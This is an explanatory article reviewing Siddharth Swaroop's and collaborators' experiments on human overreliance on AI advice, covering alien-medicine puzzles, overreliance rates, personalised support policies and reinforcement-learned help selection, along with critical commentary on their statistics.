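# Siddharth Swaroop's research on human-AI interaction and appropriate reliance

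## Who Siddharth Swaroop is and how reliance on AI is measured

Siddharth Swaroop is a machine-learning researcher who studies, among other things, how people use advice from AI systems when making decisions. Some doctors and judges now work with software that recommends an answer and leaves the final choice to them. This arrangement assumes that the person will catch the software's mistakes, but experiments have mostly not supported that assumption. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) review earlier work and note that a person with an AI adviser is usually less accurate than the AI by itself. One likely reason is that people accept wrong recommendations, sometimes on questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

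Before he studied reliance on AI, Swaroop worked on continual learning, in which a model learns from successive batches of data without going back to earlier ones. This was the focus of his doctorate at Cambridge, from 2017 to 2022. According to Swaroop's *Curriculum Vitae*, his thesis was *Probabilistic Continual Learning using Neural Networks*. In July 2022 he joined the Data to Actionable Knowledge group at Harvard, which Finale Doshi-Velez leads. Doshi-Velez describes AI support as almost always one part of a larger task. She gives the example of an agent that can find patterns in the data from someone's wearable device but cannot sleep for them.

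On his website, Swaroop describes the overall theme of his research as understanding and adapting knowledge in machine-learning models. He works on designing more efficient learning methods and on the human and social side, which includes adapting AI systems to different people so that human-AI teams perform better. The site lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, though its latest news item is from May 2025.

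He is first author of two papers on overreliance under time pressure, both written with Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Doshi-Velez. They presented the first, described above, at a conference in March 2024. The sequel is *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). The *Siddharth Swaroop* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists Buçinca first and Swaroop second on two papers about help that builds people's skill: a 2024 paper on choosing AI help by reinforcement learning and a 2025 paper on explanations that anticipate misconceptions. A later Harvard study of adaptive advice, publicised by the university's engineering school, Harvard SEAS, is by Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Gajos, without Swaroop.

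He has also written about language models, whose open-ended answers are hard to mark as simply followed or rejected, in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, with Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025). He has continued his older line of work as well. ML Anthology's *Swaroop, Siddharth* page lists a 2026 paper, whose co-authors include Doshi-Velez, on federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling everyone's data.

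### Reliance, trust and complementarity

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong or worse than an available alternative, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means using the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires some ability to tell the two cases apart.

All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, though researchers have often conflated the two. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance as what a person does with a recommendation (adhere to it or override it) and trust as a subjective attitude towards the whole system that develops over time. Trust may influence reliance, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A hurried doctor may follow a system she distrusts because she has no time to check its advice, and another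 may override a system he trusts because he is confident in his own judgement. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, treated trust as a cause of reliance worth acting on, and reduced overreliance by adaptively inserting forced pauses. But asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do with its advice. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for behavioural measures.

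The usual goal of appropriate reliance is human-AI complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Swaroop's papers use this standard. Schoeffer and colleagues use a lower one, requiring only that the final decisions be better than the AI's own. Suppose a specialist is right 80% of the time unaided, the AI 70%, and the two together 75%. The pair meets the lower standard but falls short of complementarity, because the specialist is more accurate alone.

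### Why answering first was expected to help

A recommendation already on the screen can act as an anchor. People start from it and adjust away with mental effort, and they may stop too soon, particularly when short of time. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that AI advice works this way, so a wrong recommendation shifts people's final answers towards it.

Cognitive forcing is a family of interface designs meant to interrupt that process by making people think about the problem when they decide. The simplest version asks for an answer before showing the AI's recommendation, so the person has already worked through the question and can compare the advice with their own answer. Buçinca and co-authors had found less overreliance with this design in earlier experiments, so Swaroop's group expected it to help.

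It takes longer and may also push people towards underreliance. Swaroop and colleagues point out that experts who have already spent time and effort on their own answer may pay less attention to the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues raise a similar worry, that people will anchor on their first guess instead.

People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which a questionnaire called Need for Cognition measures. In Buçinca's earlier work, cognitive forcing helped people with high scores more than people with low scores, though the low scorers presumably need the help more. Swaroop's group asked their participants four questions from the questionnaire to see whether the trait could predict overreliance.

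### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Both of Swaroop's first-author studies use the same kind of logic puzzle, which the group adapted from work by Lage and colleagues. Participants play a doctor who treats sick aliens. Each alien has a list of observed symptoms and its own "treatment plan", a set of rules that lead from symptoms to medicines. Some rules lead to an intermediate symptom, which then counts as present and can trigger other rules. The participant must choose one of five medicines, using only symptoms that are observed or that follow from the rules.

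In Swaroop and colleagues' example, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Brain fog alone triggers two intermediate rules, which establish that the alien also has low blood pressure and broken bones. Tranquilizers require a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, all of which the alien has, so they are a valid prescription. Vitamins require thirst, either broken bones or seizures, and either vomiting or aching joints. The alien has thirst, broken bones and vomiting, so vitamins are also valid. It does not meet the rules for stimulants, antibiotics or laxatives.

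That leaves two correct medicines, and the better one accounts for more of the observed symptoms. Tranquilizers account for four (migraine, thirst and bloating directly, and brain fog through low blood pressure), while vitamins account for three. So tranquilizers are the best answer, and vitamins are correct but inferior.

Including an inferior option means the design can catch a subtle kind of overreliance, in which people verify the AI's advice and stop there. When the AI recommends a medicine, it also gives a short explanation, which is always an intermediate symptom that leads to that medicine. In the printed example, it recommends tranquilizers because the alien has low blood pressure. If it had recommended vitamins and cited broken bones, a conscientious participant could check the rule, find that it holds, and submit vitamins without discovering that tranquilizers were better. The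 same check would expose a plainly wrong recommendation.

The experimenters compared three kinds of help:

- **No-AI:** the participant solves the puzzle without any AI help.
- **AI-before:** the recommendation and explanation appear together with the puzzle, before the participant answers.
- **AI-after:** the participant answers first, then sees the recommendation and explanation and may revise.

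AI-after is the cognitive-forcing design. To create time pressure, the researchers showed participants two countdown clocks, one for the whole session and one for the suggested 60 seconds per alien, with another 20 seconds to revise an answer in AI-after. Participants could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out, but the clock turned red and counted into negative numbers. The puzzles came in easy and hard versions that looked alike, so that participants couldn't tell at a glance which needed more work.

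A fictional clinic is very different from a hospital ward, but it gives the experimenters more control. They know the right answer to every question, they decide when the AI is wrong, and no participant has prior knowledge of alien medicine. However, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar logic puzzle may keep everyone thinking carefully anyway, so the cognitive forcing in AI-after may have less effect than it would in routine work.

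### Scoring and the overreliance rate

The best medicine scores 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A participant's accuracy is the average over all the questions they answered. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. On the same scale its expected accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.70.$$

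A participant who copied every recommendation without reading the puzzle would score about 0.70. Scoring higher requires departing from the AI's advice when it isn't the best answer. In the first study, the AI's first two recommendations were always the best answer, because earlier research found that early mistakes can permanently turn people against a system. The researchers adjusted the odds for later recommendations to keep the average at 0.70.

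Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how a person arrived at it. For that the group uses the overreliance rate, the share of non-optimal AI recommendations with which the person's answer agrees:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{non-optimal recommendations the answer agrees with}}{\text{all non-optimal recommendations shown}}$$

"Non-optimal" covers wrong medicines and inferior ones. For example, a hypothetical participant might see 20 recommendations, of which 12 are the best available, 4 are inferior and 4 are wrong. If the participant's answer matches the AI's on 5 of the 8 non-optimal recommendations, the overreliance rate is 5/8, or 0.625. The calculation excludes the 12 optimal recommendations.

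### What the rate leaves out

A person can agree with the AI without relying on it. Someone might work through the alien's rules, reach vitamins first, miss tranquilizers, and submit vitamins without looking at the red box where the AI's advice appears. If the AI also recommended vitamins, the answer counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis note that alignment with an AI does not show how its advice influenced the person. In 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, people decided in more than one step. A recorded first answer at least shows who changed their mind, and AI-after provides this record, which AI-before cannot.

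Swaroop and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that their rate ignores chance agreement, but give two reasons why this matters little. Chance should raise everyone's rate by about the same amount, so people can still be compared with each other. And with several medicines to choose from, a participant is unlikely to choose the same wrong one as the AI by chance. The second argument is convincing for wrong recommendations, which the researchers pick at random. It is less convincing for inferior ones, because an inferior medicine does satisfy the rules and an unaided person might well settle for it. The increase may also differ between people, since participants who are weak at the puzzles will presumably settle for inferior medicines more often. If the invented participant above would have chosen one of those five medicines anyway, the AI's influence accounts for at most 4 of the 8 cases.

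The overreliance rate also doesn't measure underreliance. For example, two participants might each follow 5 of the 8 bad recommendations (3 inferior, 2 wrong) and find the best medicine on the other 3. If one accepts all 12 good recommendations and the other rejects 6 of them, picking a wrong medicine each time, both have an overreliance rate of 0.625, but their accuracies are 0.825 and 0.525. A participant who rejected every recommendation would have a rate of zero, the best possible score.

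This is why Schoeffer and colleagues separate reliance from decision quality. In their example, an AI gives recommendations on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven. A person who follows seven of the recommendations gets every decision right if those are the seven correct ones, but only 40% right if they are four correct ones and all three wrong ones. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of it at random can expect to be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the AI's 70%.

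People who rely on an AI in opposite ways can also reach the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show how they used it. If an AI is right 70% of the time, one person might follow only 30% of its recommendations, all of them correct, and reject the rest. Another might follow 90% and reject only correct ones. Both would be right 60% of the time, but in Swaroop's terms the first has an overreliance rate of 0 and the second a rate of 1.

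Schoeffer and colleagues' arithmetic only works when there are two options, because rejecting a wrong recommendation then always gives the right answer. The alien doctor has five medicines, so a participant can recognize and reject a bad recommendation and still prescribe the wrong medicine.

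## Detecting people who overrely and changing the help they get

Swaroop's group first asked whether a deadline changes how people use AI advice. In their 2024 study, they ran two experiments with the alien puzzles. Each participant either stayed in one condition throughout (No-AI, AI-before or AI-after) or was in a "mixed" condition, which switched at random between the three from one alien to the next.

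In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with countdown clocks on screen in alternate shifts. The researchers expected more overreliance on AI-before when the clocks were running, but the difference was small and not significant (0.56 with clocks, 0.51 without), probably because people kept the habits they had formed under time pressure. Participants who started without clocks worked slowly in the first shift, sped up when the clocks appeared, and stayed fast after the clocks were gone. The other half had clocks from the start, so only about a quarter of the shifts without clocks came from people who hadn't yet worked under time pressure.

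In the second experiment, the researchers gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with clocks throughout or with none. Without clocks, AI-before and AI-after gave similar results, with people taking 76 and 79 seconds per alien and having overreliance rates of 0.41 and 0.36. Under time pressure, people with AI-before were faster but overrelied more. They took 41 seconds per alien and had an overreliance rate of 0.59, compared with 55 seconds and 0.44 for people with AI-after. Accuracy under time pressure was similar, at 0.74 for AI-before and 0.76 for AI-after.

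The large increase in overreliance reduced accuracy only slightly because the AI's advice was the best available 60% of the time, and people who accept more bad advice presumably accept more good advice too. At these speeds, someone with AI-before would treat about 29 aliens in a shift, and someone with AI-after about 22. People under pressure also needed the help more, since those with no AI scored only 0.51.

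### The scarcity effect

A policy that varies the help from question to question also changes how often people see each kind of help, which can affect how they respond to it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. In one condition, advice came at random, and participants who got less of it followed it more, which Noti and Chen called the scarcity effect.

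Swaroop and colleagues compared AI-before questions in the mixed condition with the same kind of help given every time. Without time pressure, people overrelied significantly more when AI-before was only occasional. Under time pressure, there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that time pressure had already raised reliance and that giving the help only occasionally didn't raise it further, though a smaller effect might remain under milder pressure.

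### Who benefits from the advice

In an exploratory analysis of the same data, the researchers split participants into halves by overreliance rate. Only the not-overreliers achieved human-AI complementarity. Under time pressure, the overreliers did much better than unaided people but not significantly better than the AI, so they would have done about as well by copying every recommendation.

People who agree with non-optimal recommendations less often will tend to score higher partly by definition, because each such agreement loses at least half a point. To address this, the group sorted people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, and the pattern largely held.

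The comparison with unaided people has another weakness. The researchers couldn't sort the No-AI participants by overreliance, because those participants never saw any advice, so they compared a selected half of the people who had AI with everyone who didn't. If not-overreliers are better at logic puzzles, some of their lead over unaided people comes from that skill rather than from using AI well.

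The data also suggested that AI-after could help overreliers on hard puzzles under time pressure. Their accuracy on these was 70% with AI-after and 55% with AI-before, though AI-after slowed them down. People who didn't overrely were about equally accurate with either and usually faster with AI-before.

### Finding the overreliers

Personality is only weakly linked to overreliance, and the links change from one experiment to the next, so it is hard to find overreliers with a questionnaire, which would be the easiest method. In the 2024 study, no trait significantly predicted overreliance. In the first of the 2025 study's two experiments, Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliers had significantly lower Need for Cognition and openness. In the second, those differences were not significant, but overreliers were significantly more agreeable and less neurotic (one heading in the paper reverses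 the neuroticism result). They also scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider other opinions, which the group measured only in that experiment. Both papers label some coefficients as Pearson correlations, which cannot be correct given their p-values, so only the direction and significance of these links are usable.

The 2025 study instead used probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice. In its first experiment, 147 people did a timed 20-minute shift. For the first ten minutes, the kind of help varied at random, and every fourth alien, starting with the third, was a probe. Each participant saw one type of probe, either easy or hard and with either AI-before or AI-after.

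Easy probes worked better than hard ones, as the researchers expected, since almost anyone might follow the AI on a hard puzzle. They found no significant difference between AI-before and AI-after probes, though they had expected AI-before probes to be more revealing. Easy AI-after probes did best by a small margin. After two probes, which took about six minutes on average, a statistical model classified people as overreliers or not with 92% accuracy. Adding response time, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve accuracy.

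That figure probably overstates how well two probes predict later behaviour. The model predicted each person's overreliance rate over the whole first half, which included the probes, although the introduction describes it as predicting overreliance on "subsequent trials". By a rough count, an average participant answered 13 or 14 puzzles in those ten minutes. Three were probes, and perhaps three others came with non-optimal advice. The two probes given to the model would then be about a third of the puzzles used to calculate the rate.

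Swaroop and colleagues also do not describe testing the model on people outside the data used to fit it. The 92% appears to cover only the participants who had easy AI-after probes, about 37 people if the four groups were equal. The 2024 analysis is better evidence that overreliance is stable within a session, because overreliance in the first half predicted overreliance in the second. But in the first 2024 experiment, behaviour in an opening shift without clocks did not predict who would overrely later, so a probe given in a quiet moment may reveal little about how people behave when they are busy.

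Probes also require the AI to mislead people on purpose, and the group notes that doctors may recognise a fake patient. Researchers can instead look for signs of overreliance in ordinary use. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links overreliance to patterns in how people work with a chatbot, such as hesitating before writing a prompt.

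### The personalised policy

Once they had classified a participant, the researchers chose the help for each puzzle from three yes-or-no facts: whether the person was an overrelier, whether the AI was uncertain, and whether the puzzle was hard. This makes eight combinations. For each, they went back to the mixed condition of the 2024 study and picked the kind of help that had given the highest accuracy, or the fastest if accuracy was similar. Where there was no clear winner, they simulated the alternatives from the recorded answers. This was the resulting support policy:

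| AI's advice | Puzzle | Overreliers get | Not-overreliers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Easy | AI-before | AI-after |
| Certain | Hard | AI-before | AI-before |
| Uncertain | Easy | No-AI | AI-before |
| Uncertain | Hard | No-AI | AI-before |

Only not-overreliers see uncertain advice, so overreliers cannot follow it. The theory is that not-overreliers will check the advice, find the mistake and be partway to the right answer. The earlier idea of using AI-after to slow overreliers down on hard puzzles has been dropped.

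The group tried the policy in the second half of the 147-person experiment, but with too few people to draw strong conclusions. The main test was the second experiment, in which Swaroop and colleagues gave 526 people two easy AI-after probes, classified them, and randomly assigned them to one of four policies: the personalised policy, a "maladaptive" policy (designed for the other type of person), AI-before every time, or random help. Accuracy in the table is relative to the AI's score, so zero means as accurate as the AI.

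| Policy | Overreliers: accuracy | Overreliers: seconds | Not-overreliers: accuracy | Not-overreliers: seconds | Everyone: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.03 | 32.5 | 0.05 | 50.6 | 0.04 |
| Maladaptive | −0.03 | 37.5 | 0.08 | 39.8 | 0.03 |
| AI-before | −0.03 | 31.0 | 0.09 | 43.5 | 0.04 |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 | 0.09 | 48.6 | 0.00 |

Overreliers were significantly more accurate with the personalised policy than with any of the alternatives. This is the study's main positive result, and it came from random assignment in a fairly large sample (498 of the 526 people, judging by the degrees of freedom). Over the whole sample, though, accuracy did not differ significantly between policies (p = .11), and personalising did no better than giving everyone AI-before. Not-overreliers were about equally accurate under all four policies, but significantly slower with their own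 policy than with AI-before or the maladaptive policy.

### Why not-overreliers slowed down

The slowdown surprised the researchers because not-overreliers had taken about the same time under every policy in the first experiment. They attribute the difference to people learning how to use an AI from the help they see early on. In the first experiment, everyone had ten minutes of random help, and not-overreliers learned to check the advice. In the second half of that experiment, they agreed with about 58% of inferior recommendations, which pass a check, but only 22% of wrong ones.

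In the second experiment, the switch came after about six minutes. Not-overreliers who stayed on random help still learned to check the recommendations, and followed 18% of the wrong ones. Those on the personalised policy followed 41%, and their behaviour varied much more. Some copied the AI, while others ignored it and were very slow, which raised the average time.

This analysis is exploratory, and the gap between 41% and 18% could partly reflect the form of the help rather than a learned strategy. The personalised policy gave not-overreliers all their wrong advice as AI-before. Under random help, about half of it would have come as AI-after, which generally produces less overreliance. But the same policy produced a rate of only 22% in the first experiment, after ten minutes of random help, which favours the researchers' account.

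### Whether the policy needed to be personal

The policy used information that no real system has. Swaroop and colleagues counted the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and as certain when the recommendation was best or inferior. "No-AI when uncertain" therefore removed every wrong recommendation and no others.

This is a large advantage. An overrelier who copied everything on the screen and scored 0.51 on the remaining fifth of the puzzles, as unaided people did under time pressure in 2024, would score 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.51 in total, or about 0.80. That is 0.10 above the AI, but real overreliers scored only 0.03 above it. The researchers acknowledge that a trained model may not estimate its uncertainty this well, and with more realistic estimates the gain could shrink or disappear.

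The results also suggest that withholding uncertain advice from everyone might have worked at least as well as personalising, with no need for probes or classification, although the researchers do not draw this conclusion. Not-overreliers who got the overreliers' policy, which withholds uncertain advice, scored 0.08 above the AI in 39.8 seconds per alien. With the policy designed for them, they scored 0.05 above it in 50.6 seconds. Only the difference in time is significant, but they also rated the overreliers' policy as the most helpful of the four. When the two groups are weighted by size, participants would have scored about 0.06 above the AI in 36 seconds if everyone had got the overreliers' policy, against 0.04 in 42 seconds with personalisation.

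The smaller first experiment gives some evidence against this reading. In it, not-overreliers did slightly better with their own policy than with the overreliers' policy (0.03 compared with 0.00), though the difference was not significant. The single policy also depends on the same perfect knowledge of the AI's mistakes.

Noti and Chen trained a model on earlier participants' answers to estimate when the algorithm's prediction would be closer to the truth than the person's own first answer, and they showed the advice only in those cases. The model was right 74% of the time. People advised this way made more accurate predictions than people who saw the advice on every case. The rule took account of each person's first answer but did not sort people into types.

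People may still differ in how they react when an AI withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions and withheld the AI's advice from some participants on two of the decisions. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, those who had advice withheld switched 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who always got advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own.

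All the advice was sound, so the experiment did not test overreliance. One possible explanation for the scarcity effect is that people find occasional advice more credible, but Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign of this. Still, their results are a reason to test a single policy on different kinds of people before adopting it.

### Adapting to trust instead

Srinivasan and Thomason adapt the help to the user's trust in the AI, which changes during the session. In their studies, laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses from written cases. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. If trust fell below 5, the next recommendation came with an explanation supporting it. If trust rose above 8, it came with reasons why it might be wrong.

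They also gave other participants the same explanations every time, a comparison the 2025 study lacks. Adaptive explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and adaptive counter-arguments reduced overreliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Constant explanations generally helped less and sometimes did harm. This is better evidence for adapting help than the 2025 study's, though the groups were small (20 doctors or 30 laypeople per condition). It supports responding to a person's current trust, which is different from giving them a permanent label after six minutes.

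One drawback of the method is that someone has to keep asking users how much they trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from behaviour alone, but none reliably identified when it was high or low. Their participants also found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, whereas doctors and judges often don't learn this for months, if at all.

### Long series of tasks

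Experiments might cause some of the overreliance they measure. Participants usually answer dozens of similar questions in a row, and bored people may stop checking the AI's answers. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* by having 47 people guess occupations from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. Exactly one in every five AI predictions was wrong, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. It generally rose during the series, while people spent less and less time on each biography.

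If tedium causes overreliance, shorter sessions should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues had some participants do the biographies five at a time, at least an hour apart, but these participants did not clearly overrely less. They also complained about the number of sessions, so the design may have replaced one annoyance with another. Overreliance might equally come from people trusting any AI more as they get used to it, and the experiment could not separate this explanation from tedium.

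Swaroop's participants treated perhaps 20 to 30 aliens in a row, so the objection applies to them as well. It affects what "overrelier" means, because someone who copies the AI after fifteen minutes of prescribing for aliens might check it carefully if the cases were spread over a working day. It doesn't undermine the comparisons between policies, because participants were assigned to policies at random.

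## Support policies and explanations designed to build skill

The personalised policy in Swaroop's 2025 study was meant to improve people's answers to the puzzle on the screen. Someone who works with an AI for years also needs to stay good at the task without it, and the usual kind of help does little to maintain that skill. In earlier experiments by Gajos and Lena Mamykina, people who received recommendations with explanations got no better at the task, although the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. People who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer from it, did learn.

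Buçinca led two projects on this problem with Swaroop and colleagues. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they trained a support policy to choose the kind of help that would produce the most learning, or the most accurate decisions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), they rewrote the explanation instead. In both projects, laypeople prescribed exercise for fictitious patients, a task the researchers designed with a kinesiology expert to resemble choosing a medical treatment.

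### Learning a policy from recorded decisions

In the first project, participants chose between two sets of exercises for a patient. One patient, Daniel, is a 31-year-old cook who is obese, exercises little, likes to exercise alone and indoors, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. The options are either pilates, tai chi and yoga, or running, dancing and rope skipping. The first set is better because it helps him become more flexible.

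The policy could choose among four options: no help (No-AI), a recommendation with an explanation (AI-before), the explanation alone, or a button that reveals the recommendation and explanation. For Daniel, the explanation is that pilates supports flexibility goals. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was still true but irrelevant, for example that running would use all the intensity he can manage.

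Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. The program normally learns by trial and error, which here would mean experimenting on people while they make real decisions. Offline reinforcement learning uses decisions that people have already made, so researchers can inspect the finished policy before anyone depends on it.

The program needs a description of each situation, called the state. Buçinca and colleagues used five facts:

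- whether the person's Need for Cognition is high or low
- which concept decides the question (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition)
- whether the AI is uncertain
- whether the person has answered more or less than 60% of earlier questions on that concept correctly
- whether the person did well or badly on three unaided questions at the start

The concept has four possible values and the other facts have two each, which makes 64 states. The reward for each decision is

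$$r = (1-\lambda)p + \lambda d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 1 if the person later answers an unaided test question on the same concept correctly. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0 to train for accuracy and to 1 to train for learning.

Q-learning, the training method, keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for giving help $a$ in state $s$. After each recorded decision, it updates the table:

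$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

Here $s'$ is the state at the next question and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best help available there. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each decision changes the values in the table, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. After 200 passes through the data, the policy is to give the kind of help with the highest value in each state.

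The same event can lower the value of AI-before in training for accuracy and raise it in training for learning. In an example with invented numbers, a participant gets AI-before, follows a wrong recommendation, and later answers the test question on that concept correctly. The current value of AI-before in this state is 0.60, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In training for accuracy, $r$ and $\gamma$ are both 0, so the value falls to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.54. In training for learning, $r$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the best value at the next question is 0.70, the value rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.60), or about 0.71.

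With $\gamma$ at 0, the accuracy policy doesn't look ahead. It picks the help that had the best average result in each state, which a simpler method, the contextual bandit, would also do. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses contextual bandits to learn a separate policy for each person as they work, starting with no information about them. Buçinca's policies are fixed in advance and give everyone in the same state the same help.

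### How much the data could teach

To collect training data, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Of these, 24 came with a randomly chosen kind of help, and the AI was right on 75% of those 24. People answered the other nine without help, as a test: three at the start, three halfway through and three at the end.

That gives about 3,400 decisions across 256 combinations of state and help, or roughly 13 per combination. Combinations where the AI was wrong have fewer than seven each. This is enough data to detect large, general effects, such as people doing better without bad advice, but the choices of help for individual states must be partly noise.

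The data on learning are even weaker. Each test had only one question per concept, so the reward for help across four questions depended on a single later answer, which someone guessing between two options would get right half the time.

### Two tests of the learned policies

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants. In the first test, 316 people answered 21 questions with help from the accuracy policy, the learning policy, or AI-before on every question. In the second, 964 people answered 15 questions, and the researchers added three conditions: explanations alone, random help, and a policy trained on both goals. In both tests, people also answered unaided questions before and after. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the later unaided scores adjusted for the earlier ones.

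| Test and Need for Cognition | With help: accuracy policy | With help: learning policy | With help: AI-before | Unaided after: accuracy policy | Unaided after: learning policy | Unaided after: AI-before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, high | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First, low | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Second, high | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
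| Second, low | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The accuracy policy beat AI-before by 5 to 10 percentage points in both groups and both tests, and all four differences were significant. It also beat random help and explanations alone in the second test, so the gain did not come from varying the help or from withholding recommendations altogether. People with high Need for Cognition achieved human-AI complementarity in the first test (0.75, against 0.71 for the AI), and people with low Need for Cognition did so in the second (0.77 against 0.73).

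However, like Swaroop's personalised policy, this one had perfect information about when the AI was wrong. There were only two options, so whenever the AI was wrong, the other set of exercises was right. In the first test, people with high Need for Cognition got 59% right unaided. Even if the system only withheld its wrong recommendations, someone who accepted all the correct ones and answered the remaining 29% of questions at that rate would score about 0.88. The actual score was 0.75, so people still made many mistakes on questions where the AI had the right answer.

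The accuracy policy also barely adapted to the user. The mix of help it chose did not differ significantly between the two Need for Cognition groups (p = .10). When the AI was right, both groups mostly got AI-before or the explanation alone. When it was wrong, people with high scores mostly got no help, and people with low scores got either no help or the on-demand button. For people with low scores, the button was nearly the same as no help, because they had clicked it only 21% of the time in the training data, compared with 52% for people with high scores. These results fit the 2025 study's suggestion that most of the benefit comes from hiding bad advice, whoever the user is.

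### Why learning was harder to improve

The learning policy beat the accuracy policy on later unaided questions in only one of the four comparisons, among people with low Need for Cognition in the first test (0.66 against 0.56, p = .02). In that group, it did no better than AI-before (0.64; Cohen's d = 0.06, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). The difference between the two policies may therefore be due more to the accuracy policy often withholding information people could have learned from than to the learning policy teaching well. In the second test, learning did not differ significantly across the six conditions in either group.

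Buçinca and colleagues offer several reasons. The second test had more unaided questions to measure learning better, which left fewer questions with help and so fewer chances to learn. The explanations also gave facts about exercise without showing how to weigh a patient's goals against their preferences, which the task required. The policy could choose from only four kinds of help, and only one of them, the explanation alone, had previously been shown to teach people anything.

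The explanation alone seemed to help people with low Need for Cognition in the second test. They scored 0.66 afterwards, compared with 0.58 for people who always got AI-before (p = .04). This is weak evidence because the overall comparison of learning was not significant. The same people also overrelied more, answering incorrectly on 76% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 59% for AI-before.

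This result fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing, which holds that people overrely on advice because they don't think hard enough about it. These participants apparently did think about the explanations, because they learned from them, but the explanations still misled them. Someone can learn about running from a true but irrelevant fact and still choose the wrong answer for Daniel because of it.

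People also could not reliably judge how much they had learned. In the second test, those with high Need for Cognition believed they had learned more with the accuracy policy and the combined policy than with several others, but their unaided scores showed no such difference.

### The journal version and its authors

The adaptive-advice study that Harvard SEAS credits to Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya is almost certainly this reinforcement-learning study, since its two sample sizes (316 and 964) and National Science Foundation grant match those in the 2024 preprint. Harvard SEAS reports that the study was published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* and will be presented at a conference later in 2026.

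Buçinca's website has what appears to be the journal manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Its authors are Buçinca, Swaroop, Amanda Paluch, Susan Murphy and Gajos, as in the preprint. Malaya is not an author, but she co-wrote the group's 2021 paper on cognitive forcing with Buçinca and Gajos, which may explain the mix-up. The manuscript's template still has a 2024 date, but the manuscript is evidently later than the preprint because it lists Buçinca at MIT and Swaroop at University College London.

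The experiments and main results are the same in both versions. The manuscript puts more emphasis on adapting the help and argues that learning was hard to improve mainly because researchers have few proven ways to teach people through AI advice. The second project was an attempt to develop such a method.

### Explaining why not the other option

Most AI explanations give reasons only for the AI's choice. Buçinca and colleagues call these unilateral explanations. They argue that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than what I had in mind?" A contrastive explanation answers the second question, and they argue that it should teach people more because it addresses what they have misunderstood.

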